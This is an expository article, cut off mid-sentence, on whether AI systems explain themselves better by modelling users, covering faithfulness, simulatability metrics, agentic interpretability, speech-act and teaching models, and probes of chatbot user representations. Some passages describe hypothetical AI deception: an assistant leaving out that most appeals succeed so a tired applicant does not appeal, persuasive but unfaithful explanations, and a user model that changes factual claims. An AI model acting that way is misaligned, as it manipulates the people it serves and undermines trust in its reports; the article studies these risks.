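# Can AI systems explain themselves better by modelling their users?

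## The question, its terms and the 2025 proposal

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and most AI assistants now run on one. People ask these systems about the world, but also why they gave a particular answer and what would have changed it. A good teacher fits an explanation to the person asking, and researchers have wondered since the 1980s whether a machine could explain itself better by keeping some representation of its user and doing the same. In June 2025, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* to build methods for understanding large language models (LLMs) on the models' ability to represent their users.

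Suppose a bank uses such an assistant to screen loan applications, and the assistant rates one as high-risk because the applicant's credit history is short. It has to explain the rating to the loan officer, who must decide whether to accept it, and to the applicant, who has just been refused a loan and would like to get the next one.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which presents an open-source toolkit of explanation methods from IBM, works through nearly the same case. A loan officer wants to check that a recommendation is justified, and does so by looking at past applicants who resemble the present one. A rejected applicant wants to know the few factors he could change. A bank executive cares little about individual decisions and wants assurance that the model as a whole rests on sensible grounds. A single credit model therefore needs at least three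 explanations, and the officer's would be nearly useless to the applicant.

The IBM team invented those three characters for a scenario, but work on real loan explanations supports the same point. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, contrasts what an AI scientist and an applicant need. Learning that the bank refused person A because A's profile resembles that of person B, whom it also refused, can help the scientist validate the model but is almost no help to A. Reasons that applicants find comprehensible include limited credit history, low income, an unstable job and existing debt.

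*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR (the European Union's data-protection law), also used rejected loan applications. Respondents preferred an explanation of the individual decision to a description of the whole model. One singled out explanations that tell customers what would have had to be different, because customers can act on them. The researchers also varied whether the high-risk prediction behind the rejection was correct, and saw no particular difference in the answers. This result is only qualitative, but it is a reason for caution about treating people's approval of an explanation as evidence that the system was correct.

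### User models and mental models

The assistant's *user model* is its representation of the person it is talking to, including that person's traits, knowledge, goals and misconceptions. It might represent one user as a loan officer who knows what a credit bureau does, and another as an applicant who thinks her application failed because of her salary. A user model can be explicit, like a stored profile, or implicit in the state of a neural network. The user's *mental model* is her representation of how the assistant works, which she uses to predict what it will do.

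*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between the two terms. It describes a user model as a computer's model of the user's mental model. A user model can therefore contain the applicant's mistaken idea of how the rating came about, which a good explanation would correct. Kim and colleagues use "mental model" for both the user's model of the system and the system's model of the user, so some of their sentences need a second reading.

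Mental models are hard to study. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers use the term interchangeably with related ones such as "folk theories" and "sensemaking". Researchers also study mental models through interviews, thinking aloud, free drawing, card sorting, comprehension scales and prediction tests, and each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. This vagueness matters in practice because mistaken mental models can do harm. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a .gitignore list (files that version-control software leaves alone), and who may therefore send confidential data to an outside company without noticing. Anyone assessing a claim that an explanation "improved users' mental models" needs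 to check how the researchers measured them, since a loan officer could draw a good diagram of the assistant and still mispredict its next rating.

*Tailoring* means changing the content, detail or wording of an explanation to fit a particular user. The idea that tailoring requires a user model predates language models by decades. In *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, Kass and Finin (1988) wrote about expert systems, programs that reasoned with explicit rules and could report which rules had led to a conclusion. They claimed that individual user models are essential to good explanations when users differ in their knowledge of the domain, or in their goals, plans and preferences. If everyone who consulted the bank's assistant were a loan officer with ten years' experience, one well-written explanation could serve them all. Kass and Finin also thought that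 a system could build its user model with little effort by "eavesdropping" on the conversation it was already having.

Hoffman and colleagues go further and hold that an explanation is an interaction, not a property of a statement. What counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. "The credit history covers only fourteen months" is enough of an explanation for the officer, but the applicant may have paid her rent on time for eleven years and have no idea why that is missing from her history.

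### Explaining a topic and explaining oneself

Suppose the applicant asks why, and the assistant replies that lenders regard short credit histories as risky because they give little evidence of how a person repays. This is a true statement about lending, and it would be true even if the assistant had never looked at the applicant's credit history. A *self-explanation* is a system's own account, in words, of why it behaved as it did or how it would behave, such as "I rated this application as high-risk because the credit history is short, and a longer one would have lowered the rating." This account can be correct only if the assistant looked at the credit history.

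In conversation, it is easy to confuse an AI system's explanation of a topic with an explanation of its own behaviour. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no. The explanation was correct about Morocco but gave the reader a false belief about GPT-4. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, but the distinction does not depend on the model.

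If a system gets better at teaching fractions to children by working out what each child has misunderstood, that shows it can explain fractions, but not whether it can report on its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats such reports as an ability that needs its own training, and recommends validating them with more rigorous techniques wherever the stakes are high, even after that training.

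### Faithfulness, plausibility and prediction

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating two qualities of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how well the explanation reflects what produced the behaviour. *Plausibility* is how right it sounds to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In the loan example, "because the credit history is short" is faithful because the short history did produce the rating. If the assistant had used the applicant's postcode instead, the same explanation would have been unfaithful but equally plausible.

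Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious. They conclude that researchers cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking people what they think of it. Anyone who could judge this by reading the explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will be unfaithful somewhere, and it makes sense to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs.

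There is still no settled way to measure how faithful an explanation is. Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process as reasons, so researchers use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

*Counterfactual simulatability* avoids part of the trouble by measuring how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the system's answers to related, altered questions. In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, which leads a reader to expect another "yes" for penguins. If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. In the loan example, the altered question might be the same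 application with a ten-year credit history, or the same short history with twice the income.

They turn this into two numbers. Take all the altered questions for which the explanation lets a reader infer some answer. Then

precision = (inferences that match the system's actual answer) ÷ (questions for which the reader could infer an answer).

If the officer reads the explanation, infers a rating for eight out of ten altered applications and is right about six, precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent. The two applications to which the explanation doesn't apply are not counted. A very narrow explanation, such as "Applicants with exactly fourteen months of history are high-risk", might score perfectly on precision but would be of little use to a loan officer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues therefore add *generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation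 covers.

People can guess a good deal without an explanation. Most loan officers would expect a longer history to lower the risk, whatever the assistant told them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer twice, first after seeing the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and then after seeing the explanation as well. The explanation's contribution is the difference between the two results.

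Researchers can also look for a user model inside the AI system. A neural network turns input into output by computing long lists of numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as the user's age, from those numbers. *Steering* means changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes too. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did both with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. Their probes picked out representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When they asked the chatbot about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested direct and connecting flights. After they set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A probe can show that the information is present, but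 it took steering to show that the reply depended on it. In this case, changing the user model changed a factual claim and not just the phrasing.

### Agentic interpretability

Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what AI models compute and why they behave as they do. In their 2025 proposal, Been Kim, John Hewitt, Neel Nanda, Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord say they think the field has neglected an obvious resource, which is that a large language model (LLM) can talk and so could help people understand it. They define *agentic interpretability* as a method that proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn conversation by developing and using a model of the user, which in turn enables the user to develop a better mental model of the LLM.

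That definition has three components. The first is proactive assistance, in which the model offers clarifications unprompted, suggests what to look at next and changes its strategy when the user seems lost. If the loan officer keeps returning to the applicant's income, the bank's assistant would point out, without being asked, that income had little to do with the rating. The second is multi-turn interaction, because understanding develops through question, answer and correction, and rarely from a single message. Arya and colleagues had already distinguished such "interactive" explanations from "static" ones in 2019, and noted that most of the literature, including their own toolkit, dealt with static ones. The third is a pair of mental models, in which the assistant represents what the officer knows and has got wrong, and the officer forms a picture of the assistant.

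Kim and colleagues contrast this with *inspective interpretability*, the established approach, in which researchers study a model from outside or examine its internals, without any contribution from the model. Examples include probing, highlighting the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier, and tracing the circuits that carry out some function inside a network. These methods produce something that several people can examine and debate, such as a heat map, a list of influential training examples or a diagram. A conversation produces only a transcript, which differs for every user, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end.

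The 2025 proposal acknowledges that its interactive approach has substantial drawbacks. A conversation may miss some important behaviour, and the approach assumes that the model is cooperative. The proposal recommends inspective methods for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive. Nanda has also worried that systems with better models of human psychology could become better at deceiving people.

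One motive for the 2025 proposal is that its five authors value human understanding for its own sake, while most interpretability research treats it as a means to debugging or trust. They also fear that people will fall behind, because language models may come to hold concepts that no human has. A model that acts as a patient tutor and keeps track of what its user understands could teach people some of these concepts. The authors see an opportunity to do this work now, while most models remain largely cooperative and most of their knowledge is not yet superhuman. Their summary, posted on 17 June 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, was titled *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is the prospect of people losing influence bit by bit as they defer to machines they no longer understand.

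The 2025 proposal uses a thought experiment to argue that a system needs a user model. In it, a model has every incentive to explain but no information about what the user wants or knows. If the concept is simple, the model may still succeed by using a lot of computation to build one careful explanation. If the concept is complex, it has to guess which explanation she needs or include everything that anybody might need, so it "relies on luck or verbosity". The user, meanwhile, has to keep reminding it that she is unfamiliar with string theory and only wants enough for casual conversation. Similarly, an assistant that could not tell the officer from the applicant would have to guess which of them it was addressing or send both a four-page explanation.

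This is hard to fault as a point about efficiency, but it is also close to true by definition. Kim and colleagues say a system has an implicit user model if it merely remembers that the user said earlier that she was unfamiliar with gravitational waves. By that standard, any chatbot that reads its own transcript has a user model, and the bank could supply a usable one by adding "you are writing to an applicant" to the assistant's instructions. The thought experiment compares having some information about the user with having none, so it leaves open how much a richer model, inferred by the system itself, would add to that one line.

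A bigger gap is that the proposal's examples, string theory and gravitational waves, are topics outside the model itself. Information about a listener helps a speaker choose among the true things the speaker could say. A language model has many true things to say about string theory, but it may have few to say about its own workings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they sometimes perform well and sometimes don't, and may not know, for instance, that they handle long documents badly. Their remedy, which they call co-discovery, is for the person to pose clarifying questions and hypothetical cases, and for person and model to work out together what the model is like. The loan officer could ask for the rating with a ten-year history, then with a different address, and look for the pattern. That seems a sound way to learn about the assistant. But most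 of what the officer learned would come from watching how the assistant rates applications, which he could do even if it offered no explanations.

The proposal is a position paper that reports no experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a model trained on the full history of a software project discusses with the developers what they have overlooked. In another, a chess program guides a player towards a superhuman concept through Socratic dialogue, with puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. In a third, researchers talk with a model while intervening on its internals. The paper also suggests evaluations, mostly tests of whether people can predict what the model will do or use what they have learned. Its aim was to suggest a direction, and evidence for the proposal has to come from other work.

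Some of the same people have since run an experiment on a related question, reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of a concept such as flattery or wrong answers. Then they ask the model what the word means. One description of a word for incorrect answers included the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a description, they put it into a model's prompt in place of the word and measure whether it produces the same behaviour. Most work in the area offers no such test of a model's self-explanations. The method does not include a user model, though, and works the same way whoever reads the description.

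### Five steps

The hope that AI systems will explain themselves better by modelling their users is really a chain of claims:

1. The system represents its user.
2. It uses that representation to explain better.
3. What it says is true of itself.
4. The user comes to understand the system better.
5. The exchange does not manipulate the user or lead her into misplaced trust.

A system must have a user model before it can use one to improve its explanations. Apart from that, success at one step guarantees little about success at the others.

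An assistant with no representation of its user can send everyone the same page, with the reason for the rating at the top, similar past cases in the middle and possible remedies at the end. The officer and the applicant each read the part they need. The page is true and misleads neither of them, and both understand the rating better without any user modelling. In practice, a wrong representation may cause more trouble than a missing one. For example, if the applicant is an accountant and writes like one, the assistant might mistake her for bank staff and give her an explanation that suits them instead of her.

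A representation of the user can also exist without improving any explanation. A probe might reveal that the assistant's activations encode how little the applicant knows about credit, while the assistant still sends her the officer's paragraph word for word. The paragraph is accurate, and she may get through it with an evening's effort. Or the representation may affect the wrong thing, as it did with the flights to Hawaii.

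Now suppose the assistant actually based its rating on postcode, and that people in certain postcodes also tend to have short credit histories. It tells the officer and the applicant, each in suitable words, that the applicant's history was too short. This explanation is false, but an officer who believes it will still predict most later ratings correctly. He will be wrong about customers who have a long history but live in a low-rated postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a more extreme case, in which a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People perform better with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached them. Better performance by users is therefore weak evidence that a self-explanation is true.

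An explanation can also be faithful but useless to its reader. A complete printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful by definition, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues point out, but no human could predict anything from it. Tailored explanations can fail less obviously. The applicant hears, truthfully and in plain words, that her credit history is too short, so she opens three credit cards and expects a better rating next month. This can still count as explaining on Kass and Finin's account, which they take from the philosopher Achinstein, because the speaker must intend the hearer to understand but the hearer need not actually do so.

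An explanation can be accurate and well understood and still leave the user worse off. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how a decision came about. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) starts from the observation that she is not seeking to be persuaded that the decision was correct, even when it was. A system optimised to be convincing has a different objective, and a user model gives it more information to use in persuading her. For example, the assistant's model of the applicant might include that she is tired and hates forms. The assistant accurately tells her that her history was too short, that a longer one would have changed the rating, and that appeals take eleven weeks, but leaves out that most appeals succeed. She does not appeal, even though she understands the rating better than before.

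No such selection is necessary with the officer. After a month of clear and accurate explanations about credit histories, he stops checking the assistant's fraud warnings too, although they are much less reliable. Researchers call this *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

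## How a model of the listener selects an explanation

When Kass and Finin argued in 1988 that good explanations need user models, at least one program already used one. Paris (1987), in *Combining Discourse Strategies to Generate Descriptions to Users Along a Naive/Expert Spectrum*, described TAILOR, a program that wrote descriptions and consulted a user model for the reader's level of expertise. Few readers are complete novices or complete experts, so TAILOR had several strategies for describing a thing and chose among them at each point in the text, which let it write for readers anywhere in between. The user model was explicit, as the title of Paris's doctoral thesis, *The Use of Explicit User Models in Text Generation*, indicates.

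A bank could build its loan assistant the same way. Lenders call a credit history a "thin file" when it is too short to be very informative. A programmer might write a rule that shows "thin file" to users who know credit jargon and "You have not been borrowing long enough for us to judge how you repay" to everyone else.

The rule is sensible, but the programmer has to guess at it. It doesn't show how much harm the wrong wording does, how to weigh clarity against length, or which of several true facts to mention. Researchers in psychology and AI have since developed formal accounts in which these choices follow from a prediction about the listener. The three relevant here are Rational Speech Acts, model reconciliation and Bayesian teaching.

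### Choosing words by their effect

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers generally try to be helpful, and that listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means. Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, and the resulting family of models is called Rational Speech Acts (RSA).

The speaker in their model imagines a "literal listener", who takes each word at face value and divides her belief equally among the things it could refer to. The speaker then chooses between words according to this rule:

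probability of a word ∝ exp(α × (ln(literal listener's belief in the intended meaning) − cost of the word))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the speaker works out the right-hand side for every available word and divides each result by their total. The logarithm is zero if the word makes the listener certain of the right meaning, and becomes more negative as her belief in that meaning falls. The cost can reflect a word's length or rarity. The number α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best word. When α is zero, the speaker chooses at random, and when it is very high, the speaker almost always picks the best word. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and treated all words as equally costly.

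Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate the reasoning with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, another has only glasses, and the last has neither. The speaker wants to point out a friend and can say only "my friend has a hat" or "my friend has glasses". If the friend has both, a literal listener who hears "hat" is certain which face is meant, while one who hears "glasses" gives the correct face a probability of 1/2. With α at 1 and no costs, the speaker therefore says "hat" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. A more sophisticated listener who hears "glasses" reasons that a speaker whose friend had only glasses would always say this, while a speaker whose friend had both would say it only a third of the time. If she initially thought the two faces equally likely, she now gives the face with only glasses a probability of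 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

To test the model, Frank and Goodman showed sets of three coloured shapes to people online. They asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use for a given shape, and 263 others to bet on which shape a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The correlation for listeners fell to 0.87, which is still high, without the cases where the model predicted a bet of 0 or 100.

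The fit is impressive, but the setting is very small. Outside it, speakers often say more than they need to, such as "glasses and no hat", and the 2016 review cites a large body of evidence that they are egocentric and prone to error. Most later RSA research models how listeners interpret speech, and much less models what speakers say. The framework therefore has better support as an account of how people interpret utterances than of how they choose them. That matters less for designing an assistant, which needs a good rule for choosing but need not choose as people do. The same review reports that participants tended to perform at chance in games that required deeper layers of "I think that you think", so an assistant should not rely on the applicant to decode a hint.

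*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) applies RSA to why-questions. It represents the listener's knowledge as the set of causal situations consistent with everything she knows. She already knows the fact she asks about, so an explanation has to identify which of those situations she is in. The rejected applicant knows the assistant rated her as high-risk, and wants to know which of the possible causes led to that rating.

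### The officer and the applicant in numbers

Suppose that, before hearing any explanation, the listener considers three reasons equally likely: a short credit history, a low income or a missed payment. The true reason is the short history. The assistant can say "thin file", which has an effort score of 0.2, or use the plain sentence, which has a score of 0.8. The scores are invented and represent the time and trouble each wording takes.

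Both wordings make the officer certain of the true reason, so his belief is 1 either way. The applicant understands the plain sentence, which takes her to 1 as well. "Thin file" means nothing to her, and she stays at 1/3. With α at 1, the speaker's rule gives:

| Listener and wording | Belief in true reason | ln(belief) | ln(belief) − cost | exp of that | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
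| Officer, "thin file" | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.819 | 0.819 ÷ 1.268 = 0.646 |
| Officer, plain sentence | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.449 | 0.449 ÷ 1.268 = 0.354 |
| Applicant, "thin file" | 1/3 | −1.099 | −1.299 | 0.273 | 0.273 ÷ 0.722 = 0.378 |
| Applicant, plain sentence | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.449 | 0.449 ÷ 0.722 = 0.622 |

The divisors are each listener's total, which is 0.819 + 0.449 = 1.268 for the officer and 0.273 + 0.449 = 0.722 for the applicant. The officer hears jargon about 65 per cent of the time, and the applicant hears the plain sentence about 62 per cent of the time. The reason and the two wordings were the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from the assistant's model of the listener.

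What this does for the applicant depends on whether the assistant has recognised her. If it has, her expected belief in the true reason is

0.622 × 1 + 0.378 × 1/3 = 0.748, or about 0.75.

If the assistant mistakes her for an officer, it chooses between the wordings with the officer's probabilities, but she still understands only one of them:

0.354 × 1 + 0.646 × 1/3 = 0.569, or about 0.57.

The mistake costs her about 0.18. She is still better off than with no explanation at all, which would leave her at 1/3.

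An assistant without any user model could beat both results by always using the plain sentence. The applicant would then reach 1, whereas the assistant that models her correctly still uses jargon 38 per cent of the time. The officer would also reach 1, with an extra penalty of 0.6 for words he did not need. In this example, the user model mostly saves the officer some reading. It would be worth more if no single wording suited everyone, such as if the officer needed details that would overwhelm the applicant.

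### Correcting the listener's picture

The loan calculation selects the wording for a reason that is already given. Choosing which fact to mention is often harder, because a decision may depend on dozens of facts and the listener may already know most of them. Research on AI planning offers one way to choose. A planner is a program that looks for the most efficient sequence of actions that will reach a goal, and its plans can look absurd to someone who has a different idea of what the actions do.

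In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues complain that earlier planners explained themselves in a "soliloquy", justifying a plan using their own model of the task. That can satisfy an engineer who knows the planner very well. Other people judge the plan using their own model of the task, so the researchers treat an explanation as a correction to the person's model.

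Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A single "tuck" action does both. To carry a block across a room, Fetch plans to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. The person watching thinks the robot can move without tucking, so the tuck looks like wasted effort to her. Fetch only needs to tell her that moving requires a tucked arm. Once she accepts that, the robot's plan is also the best one given what she believes.

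To find such corrections automatically, Chakraborti and colleagues write both models as lists of facts about the starting state, the goal, and the requirements, effects and costs of every action. Call the robot's list R and the human's list H. An explanation is a set of edits that turns H into a new list, H′. The best one, which they call a *minimally complete explanation*, is

the smallest set of edits such that the cost of the robot's plan in H′ = the lowest cost of any plan in H′,

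where every edit must agree with R. The procedure starts from H and tries changing one fact at a time. After each change it checks whether the robot's plan has become optimal. If no single change will do, it tries larger combinations, and it stops at the first that works.

The same method works for the loan assistant, which produces a rating instead of a plan, if "optimal" is replaced with "what the listener would expect". Suppose the applicant knows that the bank wants several years of credit history and believes that her eleven years of paid rent count towards it. The smallest correction she needs is that rent does not count. The officer already knows this, but he has not opened the file and assumes that her credit history is long, so he needs to be told that it covers fourteen months. Neither explanation of the rating would help the other person.

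A minimal explanation doesn't correct the listener's other mistakes. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this useful, and compare it to the way doctors give patients less detail than they give colleagues. But a minimal explanation can stop working when the listener learns something else. Suppose the person watching Fetch later learns that moving also requires a crouch. She doesn't know that tucking lowers the body, so she now expects a separate crouching action, and the plan looks wrong again. The researchers therefore define a second kind of explanation, which no further true correction can undo. For Fetch, it consists of the facts that tucking also makes the robot crouch and that moving requires a crouch. The applicant could have the same problem. She might accept the rating after hearing that rent doesn't count, then doubt it when she learns that phone contracts do count, because she has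 had one for nine years. Also telling her that the contract is in her brother's name would have prevented this.

How much such explanations leave out varies by problem. In BlocksWorld, a standard toy problem about stacking blocks, the human's model differed from the planner's in ten places, and correcting two or three was enough. In a problem about a planetary rover, one or two corrections out of ten were enough. In a logistics problem with five differences, the explanation had to include four or all five. The search for an explanation can be slow. On one BlocksWorld problem, it took about 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

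No people took part in these tests. The researchers created each "human" model by randomly deleting parts of the planner's own model, and they gave the planner perfect access to the result. They also assumed that the human reasons as well as the planner and can therefore work out the best plan from a corrected list of facts. But an applicant might accept every correction and still not see why the rating follows. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), acknowledges that using a mental model of the user is still a challenge, given people's cognitive abilities and hidden preferences.

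There may be more than one smallest correction, and the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to which explanation a person will want. The search procedure can weight some corrections more heavily than others, but the weights would have to come from a richer user model. Even so, the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps the basic definition of an explanation as a model update that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in the human's updated model too.

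In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, the explainer also reasons about the asker's mental model and intervenes on it, but it chooses the intervention that will be most useful to the asker later. This seems closer to what the applicant wants, because she has another application to prepare and the fact that best explains why she was refused might be one she can't change.

### Teaching by example

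An explainer can also show the listener cases, such as similar past applicants, and let her draw the conclusion. The explainer must choose which cases to show.

In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014), the teacher answers it by simulating the learner. The teacher knows the correct hypothesis h, considers each set of examples d that is consistent with it, and asks how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing d:

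P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

Here α has the same role as in RSA. Raising a belief to the power α is equivalent to taking exp(α × ln(belief)), so the teacher's formula is the speaker's formula without the cost term. The psychologists also fixed α at 1 throughout.

Suppose the applicant considers the same three reasons as before, and assumes that only one of them lies behind all the refusals. If the assistant showed her a refused customer with a short history, a good income and no missed payments, only the short history could be the reason, and her belief in it would rise to 1. A refused customer with a short history and a low income would raise it to 1/2. One with all three problems would leave it at 1/3, where it began. Under the teacher's rule, the assistant picks these cases with probabilities in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, or about 55, 27 and 18 per cent. All three are true precedents,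 but the customer most like the applicant may well be the least informative one to show her.

Shafto and colleagues add a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem, taking into account how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose those examples:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) ÷ (the same product, summed over all hypotheses)

The teacher's choice and the learner's inference depend on each other. One way to solve the two equations is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what the learner would infer, adjust the teacher's choice to that inference, and repeat until neither changes.

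They tested the predictions with a "rectangle game", in which the teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points inside or outside it for a learner who cannot see it. The model predicts that teachers will mark opposite corners rather than random points inside, because a learner who expects this can draw the tightest rectangle around them. The 18 students who played the teacher behaved as predicted. After adjustment for area, corners accounted for 87 per cent of the points inside, and 97 per cent of the points outside lay in the band nearest the rectangle's edge.

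*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) used the method to explain ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs. Participants had to predict which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", the network would give an image. To choose helpful examples, the researchers used a modified copy of ResNet-50 as a simulated learner and picked the training images that made it most likely to agree with the real classifier. They also overlaid the images with maps of the pixels that mattered most.

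Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would give the same answer they would. They predicted its answer correctly 85 per cent of the time when it was right, but only 33 per cent when it was wrong. With examples and maps, they got better at anticipating its mistakes (44 per cent) and slightly worse at anticipating its correct answers (79 per cent). Overall accuracy rose from 49.83 to 55.04 per cent, where chance would give 50.

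That gain is real but small, and it depends on the mix of images. Yang and colleagues used twice as many images that the network got wrong as images it got right. If the same rates held on a different mix, the explanations would make people's predictions worse overall once the network was right more than about 64 per cent of the time. People who need to catch errors might still accept worse predictions overall. The study also used the same model of the listener for every participant, so it supports modelling how people in general learn about the network, but provides little evidence about the value of distinguishing an officer from an applicant.

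*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that every explanation method contains a model of the learner, even if no one has written it down. For example, someone who explains a system with a page of technical charts assumes that the reader can interpret them. On this view, making the learner model explicit is better because researchers can then check it against real people.

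### Where language models may not fit

In all three accounts the speaker starts out knowing the truth. The teacher knows the rectangle, and the planner has its own model. RSA can relax this assumption. Goodman and Frank describe a speaker who is unsure of the facts and averages the value of each utterance over the possibilities, but this speaker still knows that it is unsure. Whether language models have accurate information about the reasons for their own behaviour is an empirical question. If the assistant is wrong about why it gave a rating, a good user model only makes its false explanation more convincing.

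The speaker must also want the listener to believe the truth, because the arithmetic works equally well for a speaker with a dishonest goal. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's own model. They point out that without this restriction, the planner could offer explanations that are false according to that model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) discusses a milder departure, in which speakers care about the listener's feelings as well as her knowledge, as people do when a friend asks about a haircut. The framework adds a term to the speaker's objective for how much the listener will like what she comes to believe. An assistant with such a term might tell the applicant that "several factors" were involved, because this is gentler than the truth.

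Finally, the speaker needs an accurate model of the listener. Frank and Goodman assume that speaker and listener share a vocabulary and agree on what every word means. That assumption fails when the applicant hears "thin file". The planner is given the human's model, but a language model usually has to infer one from a few lines of text, and users vary enormously. Kim and colleagues expect even expert users who went to the same school and work on the same project to each have their own preferred way of understanding a subject.

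Shafto and colleagues note that always choosing the best example is ideal when the teacher knows exactly how the learner thinks, but not when the teacher may be mistaken, so they prefer the softer rule. In the loan example, with α at 1, the applicant's expected belief in the true reason was 0.75 if the assistant recognised her and 0.57 if it took her for an officer. With α at 5, the assistant follows its user model much more strictly, and the figures become 0.95 and 0.36. An applicant mistaken for an officer then learns almost nothing. Tailoring an explanation more closely therefore helps users the assistant has understood, but makes the explanation less useful to those it has misjudged.

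The assistant could avoid this by asking her whether she knows what a thin file is, but in the basic versions of these accounts the listener says nothing. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization* explicitly treats the human learner as a passive recipient, and Chakraborti and colleagues leave refining the human's model through dialogue to future work.

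## Whether language models represent the people they talk to

The formal accounts of explanation start from a model of the listener, but developers don't build one into a language model. If the bank's assistant represents the applicant at all, it learned to do so during training, because guessing who is writing helps it predict text and give answers that raters prefer.

Early evidence suggested that models can make such guesses. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on essays by human writers and found that it accurately inferred demographic facts about the writers from the text alone. But the researchers had asked it to do this, whereas the assistant would have to work out who the applicant is without being asked, while answering a question about a loan.

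Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for such unprompted guesses inside the model. They had GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 chatbot play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, producing 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. They then trained two kinds of probe on the chatbot's activations. The "reading" probes, which they applied after a prompt asking the model about its user, identified the attribute with 94% to 98% accuracy. The "control" probes, which they applied at the end of the user's message and used to steer the chatbot, reached 91% to 96%. They took these scores as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user.

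### What the wording gives away

In *How High Is 0.6?*, an October preprint, Garg (2026) asks how well one could do on the same conversations without a language model. Garg trained a simple classifier on counts of short sequences of words and letters. Its only knowledge of English came from the labelled conversations.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
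|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The word counts did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. Garg calls the score from wording alone the *floor*, and the best possible score the *ceiling*. A probe can only show that the model has worked something out if it scores in the gap between them:

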